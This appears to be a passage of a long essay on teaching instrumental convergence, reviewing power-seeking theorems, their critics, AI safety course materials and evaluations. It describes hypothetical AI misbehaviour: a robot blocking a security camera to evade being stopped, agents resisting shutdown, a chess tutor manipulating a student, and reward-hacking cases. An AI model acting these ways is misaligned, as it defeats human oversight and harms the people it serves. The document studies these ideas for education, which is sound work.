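| The same as the second row, but only after outcomes trade places | More than half, but not certain |

Survival roughly fits the first row. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever the world does without it, and a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information also fits, in the weak sense that it never takes a lottery away, since an agent can ignore what it learns. Money and energy come closer to the second row because they can raise the chance of success for almost any goal, though Tarsney admits that this requires some idealisation. The junction belongs in the third row because B and C don't include A, but swapping A and B turns A into B, which they do include.

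Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness tautological and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney concedes that his first two results are elementary, but he thinks they still help us predict behaviour. Without knowing an agent's goal, we can infer that it would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get a position from the second row. Tarsney worries more that real choices rarely fit the first two rows, since nearly every action closes off some option.

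#### Positions that power can't rank

Tarsney proves that no complete scale of power exists, meaning one that ranks any two positions so that a random agent would tend to choose the higher. A case with four outcomes shows why. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

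| Agent's goal | Striking one out | Raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please rules out the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please raises the probability of the one good outcome. The position a random agent tends to choose therefore depends on which kind of goal is more common, and we can't work that out if we know nothing about goals. In cases like this, we can't use instrumental convergence to predict the choice without facts about how the agent got its goal.

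The difficulty shrinks when an agent has a real chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, so easy and hard agents both favor it. Perfect control is probably impossible, but nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most predictive for agents capable enough to have a good chance of gaining such power, and even they may not pursue it if they would have to sacrifice a lot or their prospects are already good. The thesis may be relatively uninformative about agents in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for total control and pursuing power is risky and rules out, for instance, a quiet private life.

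Tarsney leaves two other questions open. The first is whether an agent might be averse to seeking power as such. If so, it could turn down even a position from the second row, and "certain" would be the wrong word there. He adds that if nobody knows the agent's preferences, an attraction to seeking power seems no less likely than an aversion. The second question is whether gaining power means taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could have any topping just by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza without having taken any from the others. Once they want different toppings and stop giving way, one friend can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it.

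## What the theorems teach well and what learners read into them

The example of the cart at the junction involves no malice. Its rewards are numbers shuffled among three stops, none of which represents anyone's safety or suffering. A learner who suspects that the argument assumes a hostile machine can check all six rows of the table. The example also counters the drive misreading, because being switched off is sometimes the best outcome. Readers can confirm both points from the table instead of taking a writer's word that the machine is indifferent.

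The count also settles part of the dispute that Turner and colleagues set out to clarify. An agent with no human-like instinct for power can still usually do best by keeping its options open. Turner has since reduced the theorems to two facts, both easy to check with a bowl of fruit: a powerful agent can make more outcomes happen, and there are more ways to choose something from a large set than from a small one.

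The trouble starts with the vocabulary.

### Three phrases that mislead

The theorems use "power-seeking" more broadly than ordinary English, where it describes someone like an ambitious politician. They apply it to any action that leads to positions from which an agent could do well on average across many goals, so keeping a receipt in case you want to return something counts as power-seeking. Thorstad points out that an agent might want such a position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. A teacher can say "keeping more outcomes within reach" until the class has finished the counting exercise, then introduce the technical name.

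In the theorems, "optimal" is a much higher standard than "well trained", though the word can suggest only that. Turner and Tadepalli relaxed this standard partly because trained agents need not come anywhere near it. The ideal case is still worth understanding because some standard training methods provably reach the optimal policy if they run for long enough, but that may be longer than anyone will ever train. Turner later called it a serious error to have built the work around optimal policies for a reward function, though he still thought the theorems offered interesting insight into goals that an agent represents internally and plans with.

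The phrase "most reward functions" does the most damage, because newcomers hear it as "most of the AIs we will build". The theorems give every shuffled version of a goal one vote. Training doesn't. Suppose it makes some of the six orders at the junction ten times as likely as the others:

| Orders that training makes ten times likelier | Chance that right is the best first move |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
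| The two with A on top | 17% |
| The two with B on top | 92% |
| The two with C on top | 92% |

If training favours A, the conclusion reverses. The theorem is still true, because "most" means only that two of the three ways of tilting the odds favour going right. But engineers tilt the odds in one particular way, and counting the possible ways doesn't reveal which. Adding outcomes makes the reversal harder but doesn't prevent it. If there were ninety-nine outcomes besides "switched off", the conclusion would reverse only if goals that rank being off highest were more than ninety-nine times as likely as those favouring any other single outcome. If they were a thousand times as likely, staying on would be best only 9 percent of the time.

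Learners shouldn't take much comfort from this. People mostly train machines to do jobs, and a machine usually has to keep running to finish its job, so training may well make staying on more likely. A commenter on GreaterWrong argued that the only non-arbitrary way to weight goals is by how likely actual training is to produce them, and that nobody has shown this weighting to be malign. That seems to me to describe correctly what the theorems leave open, and it counts against confident optimists as well.

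### Most goals and most plans

In January 2026 Turner criticised a popular way of explaining the thesis. Zack M. Davis, who writes about AI risk, had said in a group discussion that instrumental convergence is a fact about reality, meaning the space of possible plans, and not about AI psychology. Rob Bensinger had given a fuller version in 2023. He imagined drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, knowing only that it would achieve something superhumanly ambitious, such as fast-running whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain in software). Bensinger expects that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone. On his account the danger comes from the task and doesn't require a mind that hates humans.

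Bensinger's argument is one of the best replies to the malice misreading, because a written plan can't hate anybody. Turner first objects that it isn't instrumental convergence. Bostrom's thesis is that the same means are useful for most goals, whereas Bensinger's argument is about most plans for reaching one hard goal. Turner calls the latter *success-conditioned convergence* and admits that he was slow to notice the difference himself.

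Evidence for a claim about most goals doesn't establish a claim about most plans for one goal, or the reverse. Money is useful to people with all sorts of ambitions, which is a claim about most goals. Most routes up a certain mountain may be deadly, which is a claim about most plans for one goal, and it would hold even if only one person had ever wanted to climb that mountain.

Turner's second complaint is that both claims depend on how an AI selects its plans. He uses "AI psychology" for anything that affects how the system decides what to do next, including its goals, rules of thumb and search methods. To show what is fixed regardless of psychology, he imagines standing in a long hallway with a few minutes to spare. A one-way door at one end leads to baskets of bananas, and one at the other end leads to crates of apples. He can't have both, whatever he thinks or wants. But the building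 doesn't determine whether he goes for the apples or the bananas, or stays where he is.

The same division applies to dangerous plans. Suppose the best dangerous plan for some project has a 90 percent chance of success and the best safe plan has a 70 percent chance. Turner calls this 20-point gap the alignment tax, and it is a fact about the world. A system that ranks plans only by their chance of success will choose the dangerous one, while a system that refuses dangerous plans will choose the safe one and fail more often. If a task had no safe plan, as in Turner's example of torturing everyone forever, the danger would be in the task itself, but neither Davis nor Bensinger claims that about brain emulation.

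Drawing a plan at random is also a way of selecting one. An AI that was averse to lying would settle on different plans from one that hated people, and neither would draw its plans from Bensinger's distribution.

#### How much the number of dangerous plans matters

Turner grants that his opponents have a point. Suppose 1,000 plans would succeed, 990 of them dangerous, and an AI draws plans at random until one passes a safety check. If the check catches every dangerous plan, the AI always ends up with a safe one. If it misses one in ten, 99 dangerous plans can pass along with the 10 safe ones, and the AI picks a dangerous plan about 91 percent of the time. To bring that down to 9 percent, the check could miss only one dangerous plan in a thousand. The proportion of dangerous plans therefore determines how good the selection has to be, at least for a system that searches at random.

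One reader argued the point by comparison with a gas. Two equal containers are joined by an open sliding door, and you want to close it with more than 55 percent of the particles on the left. With 100 particles you would succeed about 14 percent of the time. With 10,000 you would practically never succeed, and the obvious explanation is that hardly any arrangements of the particles look like that. Somebody could in principle work the door quickly and precisely enough to sort the particles, but the explanation still holds for ordinary people closing ordinary doors. The reader suggested that "most successful plans are deadly" might explain the danger from real AI systems equally well, but took no firm view and objected only that Turner hadn't ruled it out.

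This is the best reply to Turner. Training and planning both sort, unlike an ordinary hand on a door, so the better question is whether they sort for safety well enough. Neither the gas analogy nor the hallway analogy can answer that. Turner leaves room for a weaker conjecture, that optimising hard for success tends to produce systems that select dangerous plans, largely because there are so many such plans. He also says plainly that he isn't arguing that advanced AI is safe.

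Another reader worried about the word "psychology", which suggests a humanlike mind, though Turner means only that the internal process matters. Turner invited alternatives and offered "No instrumental convergence without considering how the AI will make decisions". He admitted this wasn't snappy, but it is the better wording for newcomers.

#### What Turner has done with his own theorems

Turner hasn't always been so guarded. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he used the 2021 paper to support his view that maximising an objective was the wrong frame for getting the properties people want from a powerful AI. In 2024 he criticised arguments he considered unsound in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, writing that there wasn't good evidence that future language models would threaten humanity without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task. At that time he worried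 about people turning models into agents and giving them huge projects, competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, misuse by states, and the concentration of wealth and power in systems nobody can inspect.

The mathematics stayed the same while its best-known author changed his mind about what it supports. A class can learn from this that citing a theorem doesn't settle the discussion.

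### Thorstad's case against the strong thesis

Thorstad does not dispute the proofs, but *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) lists five challenges to using them as evidence of catastrophe. In June 2026 he argued that neither the theorems nor the usual informal argument supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, his name for the extreme claim about agents seeking power until humanity is permanently disempowered.

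The informal argument starts from the claim that people will probably deploy misaligned systems, meaning ones with goals we wouldn't want them to have. Thorstad replies that this definition is far too broad, since it includes a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity, or value some other goal so strongly that the progress it could realistically make would outweigh that harm. The known failures are much milder. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests.

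Thorstad adds that these were simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean much better. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because an answer to a hypothetical question doesn't show how a system would act during a long task with real tools. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks for evidence that small failures grow into enormous ones.

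Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about degree. Nation-states seek power, but a state needn't obliterate its competitors, because it may value the people living in them at least a little.

#### Counting sheep

Thorstad's first objection to the theorems is that a tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't easily stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources at others' expense. A supporter can fairly answer that resistance to shutdown is bad enough, because people would lose their means of correcting even a mildly mistaken goal. This is a serious claim, though more limited than the claim that AI would cause human extinction.

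His next objection, which is a good exercise for students, replaces the single "switched off" state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which an agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. At the junction, this would mean replacing A with, say, ten dream rooms. The best of the twelve randomly rewarded outcomes is then on the left with probability 10/12, so under most reward functions the cart goes to Dreamland.

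If that prediction is right, engineers can easily make machines harmless. It may instead be wrong, presumably because any sensible agent would see the ten rooms as much the same, in which case counting states doesn't reliably predict what agents do. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this second answer.

A supporter could reply that training gives agents goals about things outside Dreamland, such as parcels or paperclips, and that all the dream rooms are equally useless for those goals. That is reasonable, but the prediction then depends on an assumption about where goals come from, and the original count was supposed to work without one.

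#### Helping an old lady across the road

Thorstad's last objection is to the shuffling. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who likes robbery, but it doesn't show that Thorstad could easily have become that person. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 ways of assigning the four numbers rank a crime highest, compared with one of two before, yet he is no more likely to commit one. We therefore learn little about an agent from what most rearrangements of its values would favour, unless its upbringing or training could easily have produced those rearrangements.

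Krakovna and Kramar supply the best answer to this objection. They count only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training, so their result no longer depends on goals that training would have eliminated. It still assumes that training picks at random among the remaining goals. Thorstad could deny that too, since a person brought up to help old ladies doesn't choose at random how to treat old men.

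Tarsney offers a different kind of reply, about how much proof anyone needs. He writes that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". An argument can therefore fail to show that something is likely and still leave too much risk to ignore. Tarsney isn't estimating that chance or claiming that the goals of real systems will be random.

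### Gallow's random agent

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has desires drawn at random, and asks what she would do. Like Thorstad, he doesn't infer that an agent will pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his own goals, for example, but he values the time it would take more than the money.

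He then proves that for any two plans, random desires are equally likely to favour either. He finds no general tendency towards most of the goals on Bostrom's list, including survival and resources. But he does find that Sia will be somewhat biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards choices that leave more options later, and, in many decisions, towards keeping her present desires.

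Sia's tendency to keep her desires has the same structure as the junction. If she keeps them, she can later take whichever she prefers of two prizes, whereas if she changes them, she is sure to take the first prize. So she compares the better of two outcomes with a single outcome, and if all three values come from the same random source, keeping her desires is the better choice two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes even this tendency, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

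Gallow gives the example of a game of Russian roulette. In each round Sia can stop safely, or pull the trigger with a one-in-six chance of dying and, if she survives, choose again. With a limit of five rounds she has six plans: stop at once, stop after one, two, three or four pulls, or never stop. Five of the six begin with pulling the trigger, so if every plan is equally likely, she will probably risk her life to reach more decisions. A bias towards having more choices is therefore different from a bias towards survival, though learners and some experts treat them as the same.

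He also warns against taking "more likely" to mean "likely". People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

#### Whole plans and first steps

The best reply appeared in the comments on a draft hosted on GreaterWrong. The commenter accepted that any two complete plans are equally likely to win, but said we should instead compare how plans begin, and ask whether the winning ones tend to start the same way. Suppose an agent has 100 steps in which to move a dial, and each step moves it by 0.01, for a total of 1. If the agent spends its first step on a tool that makes every later step ten times as large, it can move the dial by 9.9. Getting the tool could therefore be the best first step for goals that require different dial positions.

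Gallow answered that he wasn't confident what would happen in such a case. Plans that open up more choices have the advantage of being more numerous, but they may also leave more to chance, and he couldn't say which effect would be larger. The commenter replied that neither effect would apply if the world were fully predictable and the number of available actions stayed the same.

The disagreement depends on Gallow's assumption, which other commenters also attacked, that Sia's rating of each possible world is independent of her rating of every other. She might love a world with 1,000 paperclips and loathe one with 1,001. If goals can be that erratic, the tool gives no advantage, because just as many complete histories begin without it. But if similar futures get similar ratings, as they do under the goal "turn the dial as far as possible", the tool is useful for a great many goals. Most goals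 that people can describe are orderly in this way. The commenter's reply is therefore strong, but it needs an assumption about what goals are like, and Gallow's central complaint is that the thesis needs such assumptions.

### Using the mathematics in a class

Telling newcomers that instrumental convergence is "just a fact about plans" avoids implying that the machine is hateful, but it may also obscure the engineers' role. A beginner who hears that the danger is in the task itself could reasonably conclude that no design would help, which is the inevitability misreading. Bensinger's wording doesn't go that far, because he describes a plan drawn at random and nobody proposes to run an AI that way. But beginners are likely to remember the slogan and forget the random draw. A teacher could instead say that the world determines which plans would work, but that which of them an AI carries out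 depends on how it chooses.

The counting version suits learners who object that the whole idea comes from projecting human motives onto machines, since it gives them something to check. It also suits students who like puzzles or already know some probability. The formal papers are harder to follow. One reader of Gallow's draft said that much of it confused him and that it hadn't changed his beliefs about instrumental convergence, mostly because he hadn't understood key parts of the argument. He was willing to read and comment on a philosophy draft, so an ordinary beginner will probably struggle more.

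Others don't rely on the theorems. A commenter in *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* compares demanding a proof to refusing to believe in gravity until physicists had written down the equations, when everyone could already see that things fell. The comparison works for the claim that resources are useful, which hardly anyone disputes, but it works badly for the claim that agents will seize them. Dropped objects reliably fall, while people with goals often don't take their neighbours' property.

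Any class that uses the junction should also fill in the table of tilted odds, right after the six rows. The teacher can then name a real job, such as delivering parcels or answering one question and stopping, and ask which row training for that job would resemble. Students will disagree, and to defend their answers they will have to discuss how the system was trained and what it learned to aim at.

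## What courses and explainers do, and what they report

Introductory courses rarely ask beginners to work through the theorems. Most newcomers get a definition, an example or two, and a discussion. Richard Ngo, who designed an eight-week reading course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, offered a 15-minute video about the theorems as further reading. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do.)

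The definitions are nearly the same everywhere, but the examples and settings vary. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a group at the university, runs a fellowship, and MAIA's *Week 4* is the outline for its session on threat models. Google DeepMind offers a 75-minute course of short talks and exercises, for which Shah and Krakovna, in *AGI safety course workbook*, provide a toy robot and ask learners to invent an example of their own. *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021) lists the readings for Ngo's course in early 2022. The shortest introduction is an article, AISafety.info's *What is instrumental convergence?*

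| Introduction | Example | Place in the sequence | Stated aim | Express denial of malice or inevitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA's fellowship | Left to the readings and a video | Week 4, after two weeks on how systems fail to follow human intentions | Explain the idea and why it is central to concerns about advanced AI | None in the outline |
| DeepMind's exercise | A robot that scores a point for each box it pushes into a hole | Before the exercise on how wrong goals arise | Design an example of an instrumental subgoal | None in the workbook |
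| AGI Safety Fundamentals, early 2022 | Left to a chapter by Bostrom | Week 2, alongside readings on faulty rewards and wrongly learned goals | Explore how and why AGI might develop goals that conflict with ours | None in the week's summary |
| AISafety.info's article | A charity donor, a thirsty person and a paperclip maximiser | Stands alone | Define the thesis | None |

Leaving out a denial of malice may not matter much, since none of these examples involves malice, and people can accept a disclaimer and still picture the AI as a character. Some beginners' texts do include a denial. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the point of recent experiments isn't that today's AI systems are "conscious, evil, or plotting against humans". This corrects a misreading of the experiments but doesn't explain what a subgoal is.

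Leaving out the conditions does more harm. Fellows read in MAIA's overview that a wide range of goals lead to "dangerous subgoals like self-preservation and resource acquisition". The first half summarizes the thesis fairly, but the lifeboat charity's reserve fund is also resource acquisition, and it endangers nobody. Fellows who learn that the subgoals are dangerous by definition won't think to ask when they are. They could also meet the learning objective, to explain the idea and why it worries people, without naming a case where a subgoal doesn't help.

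MAIA's core readings include a 2018 video by Robert Miles, *Why Would AI Want to do Bad Things? Instrumental Convergence*. The papers by Omohundro and Bostrom are only recommended. Miles's title is a good question for beginners, who may well arrive with it, and the last two words name the answer. But the title also contains both misreadings about motive, because "want" suggests an urge and "bad things" suggests an evil purpose. A fellow who reads the syllabus but skips the video sees only the question and its assumptions.

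### Where the idea comes in the sequence

The order of topics affects what instrumental convergence seems to explain. MAIA's fellows first learn how training can produce a goal nobody intended, and MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a summer reading group, uses the same order. Participants in both have a reason to think the final goal might be wrong before they reach subgoals. DeepMind's learners start with subgoals and have to accept without a reason that the final goal is wrong until the next exercise.

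The Center for AI Safety's textbook covers power-seeking in its opening chapter, before the chapter on how machine learning works. The topic appears under the heading "Rogue AIs", between goal drift and deception. That heading is unfortunate for a reader who already expects a rebellion, and so is the placement, since deception sounds like something a villain does. The AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, begins with capabilities and then divides risks into three main categories, including misalignment and misuse by people. Its students therefore learn early that AI can do great harm without having any goal of its own.

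There are reasonable arguments for each order, but none of these teams reports having tried two orders and compared what students understood.

### A robot, some boxes and a camera

Shah and Krakovna's exercise comes closest to the five steps. They begin with a program that goes through every possible plan, predicts and scores the consequences of each, and carries out the plan with the highest score. According to a note on the robot example, the example involves no machine learning. Learners can see that the argument assumes planning, and that nobody is claiming a chatbot works this way.

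In the example, people want one box in the hole, but the robot scores a point for every box that goes in. A security camera watches the robot as a precaution. Suppose there are four boxes, and someone watching the camera will stop the robot as soon as one has gone in. If the robot leaves the camera alone, it scores 1. If it uses one box to block the camera's view, it can push in the other three and score 3, so it blocks the camera.

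Suppose the camera only makes a recording and nobody will step in. Blocking the camera still scores 3, but leaving it alone scores 4, because the robot doesn't use up a box blocking it. If the robot scored a point for the first box only, it would get 1 whether or not anyone was watching. These two variations take a minute on a whiteboard and show learners exceptions that the written introductions lack.

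The workbook is weaker on what counts as a convergent subgoal. Of the six it offers to choose from, four are familiar from Omohundro and Bostrom. The other two are tricking humans into thinking the system is helping them and overcoming their ability to stop it. Both can follow from the argument, but only where people are an obstacle and the system could succeed. The workbook lists them with the rest as though they were equally general, which makes humans the opponent again, like Black in the chess examples.

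The second exercise, which is about classifying failures, may also confuse someone coming from the first. In one case, a program playing the video game *Qbert* lures an enemy off a cliff, earns enough points for an extra life, and repeats this forever. A learner who has just read "stay alive" in a list of subgoals could easily take the extra lives as proof of a survival instinct. But an evolutionary process selected the program for its score, and nothing in the case shows that it planned anything.

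In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Shah disagreed with the common view that AI systems will probably end up with catastrophically wrong goals unless people make a massive effort to prevent it. He said there was "no particularly compelling argument" that this happens by default. He evidently sees no conflict between his position and teaching the subgoals, because the exercise is to suppose a wrong goal and work out what would follow. A teacher who borrows the exercise should say explicitly that the wrong goal is an assumption.

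### The chess teacher

One reader of the DeepMind course posted an answer to the first exercise. In the answer, a system is supposed to teach a person chess, up to the level of a strong club player, by adjusting the difficulty. Its misaligned goal is to play as many turns of chess as possible, and its instrumental subgoal is to keep operating. The reader wrote that the system would play cautiously so that games last longer, make confusing moves that slow the student's learning, and let the student improve just fast enough not to quit.

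This answer is good because the reader invented a new case instead of repeating the coffee robot, distinguished the designers' aim from the system's goal, and described harm to the student without any hatred or fear. A reader who thought instrumental convergence implied malice would probably have invented a tutor that enjoys humiliating beginners.

But one of the subgoals is the same as the goal, since making a game last longer is playing more turns. Keeping the student from quitting is a real subgoal, because a student who quits plays no more turns. Continued operation is also a real subgoal, though none of the three behaviours shows the system protecting it.

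The answer also has only one final goal, so it can't show convergence. A teacher could add two more tutors, one that aims to get the student to a target level as quickly as possible and one that aims to sell chess books. All three need the student to come back next week, but only the tutor that counts turns benefits from dull, drawn-out games. Once the student reaches the target level, the tutor with that goal no longer needs the lessons, which introduces the condition about time.

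The reader added that deliberate planning might be infeasible here, but that training could lead to the same outcome. This is plausible, and it changes the explanation, because a program rewarded in training for long games may prolong them out of habit, without predicting anything about the student. To distinguish habit from planning, one could make long games unhelpful, for instance by telling the system that the student leaves after any game longer than an hour. A planning system that used this information would shorten its games. The workbook has blanks for an environment, a task, a misaligned goal and a subgoal. Adding a fifth blank, for a change that would make the subgoal useless, would reveal most of these problems.

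### What changed between editions

The comments on Ngo's early 2022 curriculum contain the clearest record of a learner's misunderstanding and a teacher's response. A participant from the first round wrote that before the course they had never considered that AGI might not be goal-directed. They had reasoned that because AI involves an objective function, a superintelligence must have the goal of optimising the world accordingly. They traced this assumption to popular introductions, including Yudkowsky's, and pointed out that the new core readings for week 2 relied on it too. Ngo agreed and replaced one reading with part of a report by Joe Carlsmith that covers the question.

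In the edition from later in 2022, Ngo moved Carlsmith's report to the further readings, but he included discussion prompts that test the same assumption. In one, he asks whether an AI that cares only about the next short period would still have convergent instrumental goals. In another, he asks when it is useful to describe a chess program as having the goal of winning and how that differs from a human goal, then asks the same about corporations and countries. These are the best questions in any of the courses, because a student can't answer them by reciting Bostrom's list. Ngo told participants they needn't think about the prompts beforehand, so facilitators had to find time for them.

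Ngo's summary of Bostrom's argument became stronger between editions, and both versions are stronger than Bostrom's own conclusion. In the earlier edition, Ngo credits Bostrom with arguing that almost all goals would give an AGI an incentive to misbehave, for example by pursuing survival and resources. In the later edition, the example is "trying to seek power over the world".

AISafety.info's article changed in the same direction. Both versions explain instrumental goals with the example of a donor who would stop giving to a charity on learning that the money helped nobody. This gives learners a useful test for any supposed subgoal, which is whether the agent would drop it once it stopped helping. The earlier version ends with people who want different things but converge on making money or going to college. In a preview of the redesigned site, *What is instrumental convergence?* ends with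 the claim that a goal-directed AI "would by default want to seize control of the world".

That sentence goes straight from the usefulness of resources to a bid for total control, skipping the steps Thorstad separates. It also follows a claim that the reasoning applies even to goals that sound limited, because more resources and fewer threats always raise the chance of success. A robot with one coffee to deliver might slightly raise its chance of success by first acquiring a second café, but it would deliver the coffee late. The redesigned article is shorter and easier to read than the old one, but less accurate on this point.

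#### From a unit title to the optional list

From 2023 the team behind AGI Safety Fundamentals worked as BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people to work on risks from AI. The second unit of its course *AI Alignment (2023)* was called "Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence". A participant's notes, *My notes from the AI Alignment Course by BlueDot Impact*, list this as the old title and "What is AI safety?" as the new one. In *Unit 2* from a later version of the course, Bostrom on instrumental convergence, Carlsmith's report and the power-seeking theorems are all optional.

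Jones (2024) found in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that most of the optional further resources rarely had more than 20 readers among the participants. The core readings of the later unit include two on how catastrophe might come about and why alignment could be hard. Instrumental convergence may well come up there, but participants no longer have to read a text devoted to it. Designers of more advanced courses may not expect this. In the comments on *How educational courses help build fields*, someone sketching a follow-on theory course lists instrumental convergence among the things students should already understand.

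BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) does not mention students misreading instrumental convergence. It explains that the team dropped an introductory "week 0" because it had confused people, that this moved some first-week material into the second week, and that a session on robustness and control filled a gap. The team otherwise saw no need for drastic changes because feedback had been excellent.

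BlueDot Impact now sends most beginners to a course called *AGI Strategy*. Before designing its new set of courses, the team talked to more than 50 experts about questions such as how soon dangerous systems might arrive and how costly they would be to control. BlueDot's *Course portfolio vision* reports that these conversations led the team to the idea of defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection. An early 2026 outline of *AGI Strategy* included a unit in which participants chose among four threats: concentration of power, gradual disempowerment, pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. By September, that unit had a part called "Loss of Control", alongside authoritarianism and biological misuse. The course had also gained a discussion of the July attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and a part called "Examining the objections".

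A learner on this course probably first encounters the danger through a scenario or a news story, and learns the reasoning about subgoals later, if at all. The objections are a welcome addition, since one reader of the older AGI Safety Fundamentals materials had wanted more counterarguments.

### What teachers say goes wrong

A university lecturer about to teach her AI safety course for the fourth time wrote down what can go wrong in such courses. She said most of these problems hadn't happened in her own classes, but she expected them to happen somewhere as more people taught the subject, and had planned her course to avoid them.

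Her first worry was that students would see misaligned AI as inevitable because the problem looks too hard and the time too short. Her remedy is to describe current work on alignment and governance, tell students they could join it, and discuss a pause in AI development. This is a sensible response to despair, but it doesn't correct the misreading that misalignment is inevitable. A student can believe that every capable AI will turn against people unless researchers stop it, and still be hopeful that they will. To correct the misreading, the student needs an example in which the reason to resist shutdown disappears, such as the coffee robot once it has delivered the coffee.

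She also warned that talk of systems that "all of a sudden become a threat to humanity" will confuse students who have no context. She would start with the foundations of AI and the old debate between symbolic and network-based approaches, then work up to today's language models. She also worried that students who like building things may get carried away by technical progress, that others may think AI ethics matters more, and that some will take the course only to have it on their transcript. She didn't list the belief that machines will hate us among her worries. Perhaps students who choose a university course on AI safety seldom believe this, or perhaps nobody asked them.

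In the lecture slides *Societal Impacts and Agent Safety*, Ammanabrolu guards against two opposite errors. One slide puts "There will be no issues" at one end and "AI will kill us all" at the other, with "A secret third thing" as another option. The joke lets students hold a position in between before they have heard any argument, but it doesn't describe that position.

BlueDot's teachers reported nearly the opposite of the lecturer's first worry. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 retro* identifies session 2, whose title once included instrumental convergence, as the weakest of the course. Its readings were the only ones with an average rating of 4 or less out of 5, and the team thought its learning objectives were unclear. Some facilitators felt the course wasn't clear enough about its focus on catastrophic risk. The team agreed, and wrote that participants commonly failed to grasp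 the impact of such risks or misunderstood which parts of AI safety the team wanted them to work on. By the team's standards, these participants weren't alarmed enough. The evaluation doesn't show whether they had misread the argument or had understood it and doubted it.

### What the evaluations measured

Jones collected 6,118 ratings of core readings on the March 2024 course, averaging 4.35 out of 5, and 8,400 ratings of all readings, averaging 4.27. Videos were rated higher than other core resources, at 4.5 against 4.3. About three-quarters of participants attended the last learning session, and 36 percent submitted a project, a share that rose to half on the next course.

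A high rating can mean that a reading was clear, enjoyable or convincing. One participant marked an article down, commenting "This just wasn't super convincing?", and Jones replied that many others had found it convincing. Organisers also consider persuasiveness when they choose texts. In a discussion under *Reflections on Lens Academy*, about a new course based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an organiser calls the book imperfect but "relatively compelling" as an introduction to the risk of AI takeover.

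The host of the podcast AXRP surveyed people about learning resources more generally. He got 99 usable sets of ratings, after a fault corrupted the results of anyone who went back and changed an answer. Miles's videos averaged 2.7 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 4, about the same as Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at 2.6. As something to recommend to newcomers, they averaged 3.4 both among people paid to do technical alignment research and among people trying to enter the field. Only the AGI Safety Fundamentals course matched or beat that score, apart from a training camp that had only two ratings from people trying to enter the field. Most respondents were already interested in alignment research. The figures are good evidence that such people like Miles's videos, but they cover all his videos together, and the host didn't ask what viewers had learned from the one on instrumental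 convergence.

The courses also have a purpose beyond teaching. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why we run our AI safety courses* tells participants that the organisers believe they could help reduce catastrophic risk. In keeping with that purpose, the team looked at careers. Of those who took the 2022 course, it counted 123 who were later working roughly full time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start, and estimated that 20 of them wouldn't have been without the course. These figures don't measure whether graduates still believe that AI systems have a survival instinct.

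BlueDot came closest to measuring understanding in June 2024, when it added comprehension questions to each session and interviewed participants. Most interviewees could recall the gist of the main alignment techniques. Participants graded their own answers. Self-grading can catch a forgotten definition, but someone who mistakes instrumental convergence for a drive will probably read a sentence about self-preservation, decide it matches what they wrote, and give themselves full marks.

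None of these evaluations or surveys reports testing whether people came away with the malice, drive or inevitability misreading, or with the opposite belief that a machine without malice must be harmless. The courses offer the judgement of experienced teachers on this subject, which deserves some weight, particularly where a teacher describes a real exchange with a student, as Ngo does in his comments.

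BlueDot could do the testing with little extra effort in two activities it already runs. In one, which participants often named as a favourite, they research a topic and explain it to a partner. When the topic is instrumental convergence, a facilitator could write down the verbs they use and the motives they attribute to the AI. In the other, participants vote on a series of statements, and Jones found that they agreed too much for a lively discussion. "A capable AI will resist being switched off, whatever its goal" would be worth adding to the list.

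## What researchers said when the argument was put to them

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers and recorded what they said straight after hearing about instrumental convergence. People who run courses seldom record these reactions. Gates picked 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and chose the other five on recommendation. Eighty-three of the 97 agreed to have their anonymised transcripts shared on the project's website, *Interviews*.

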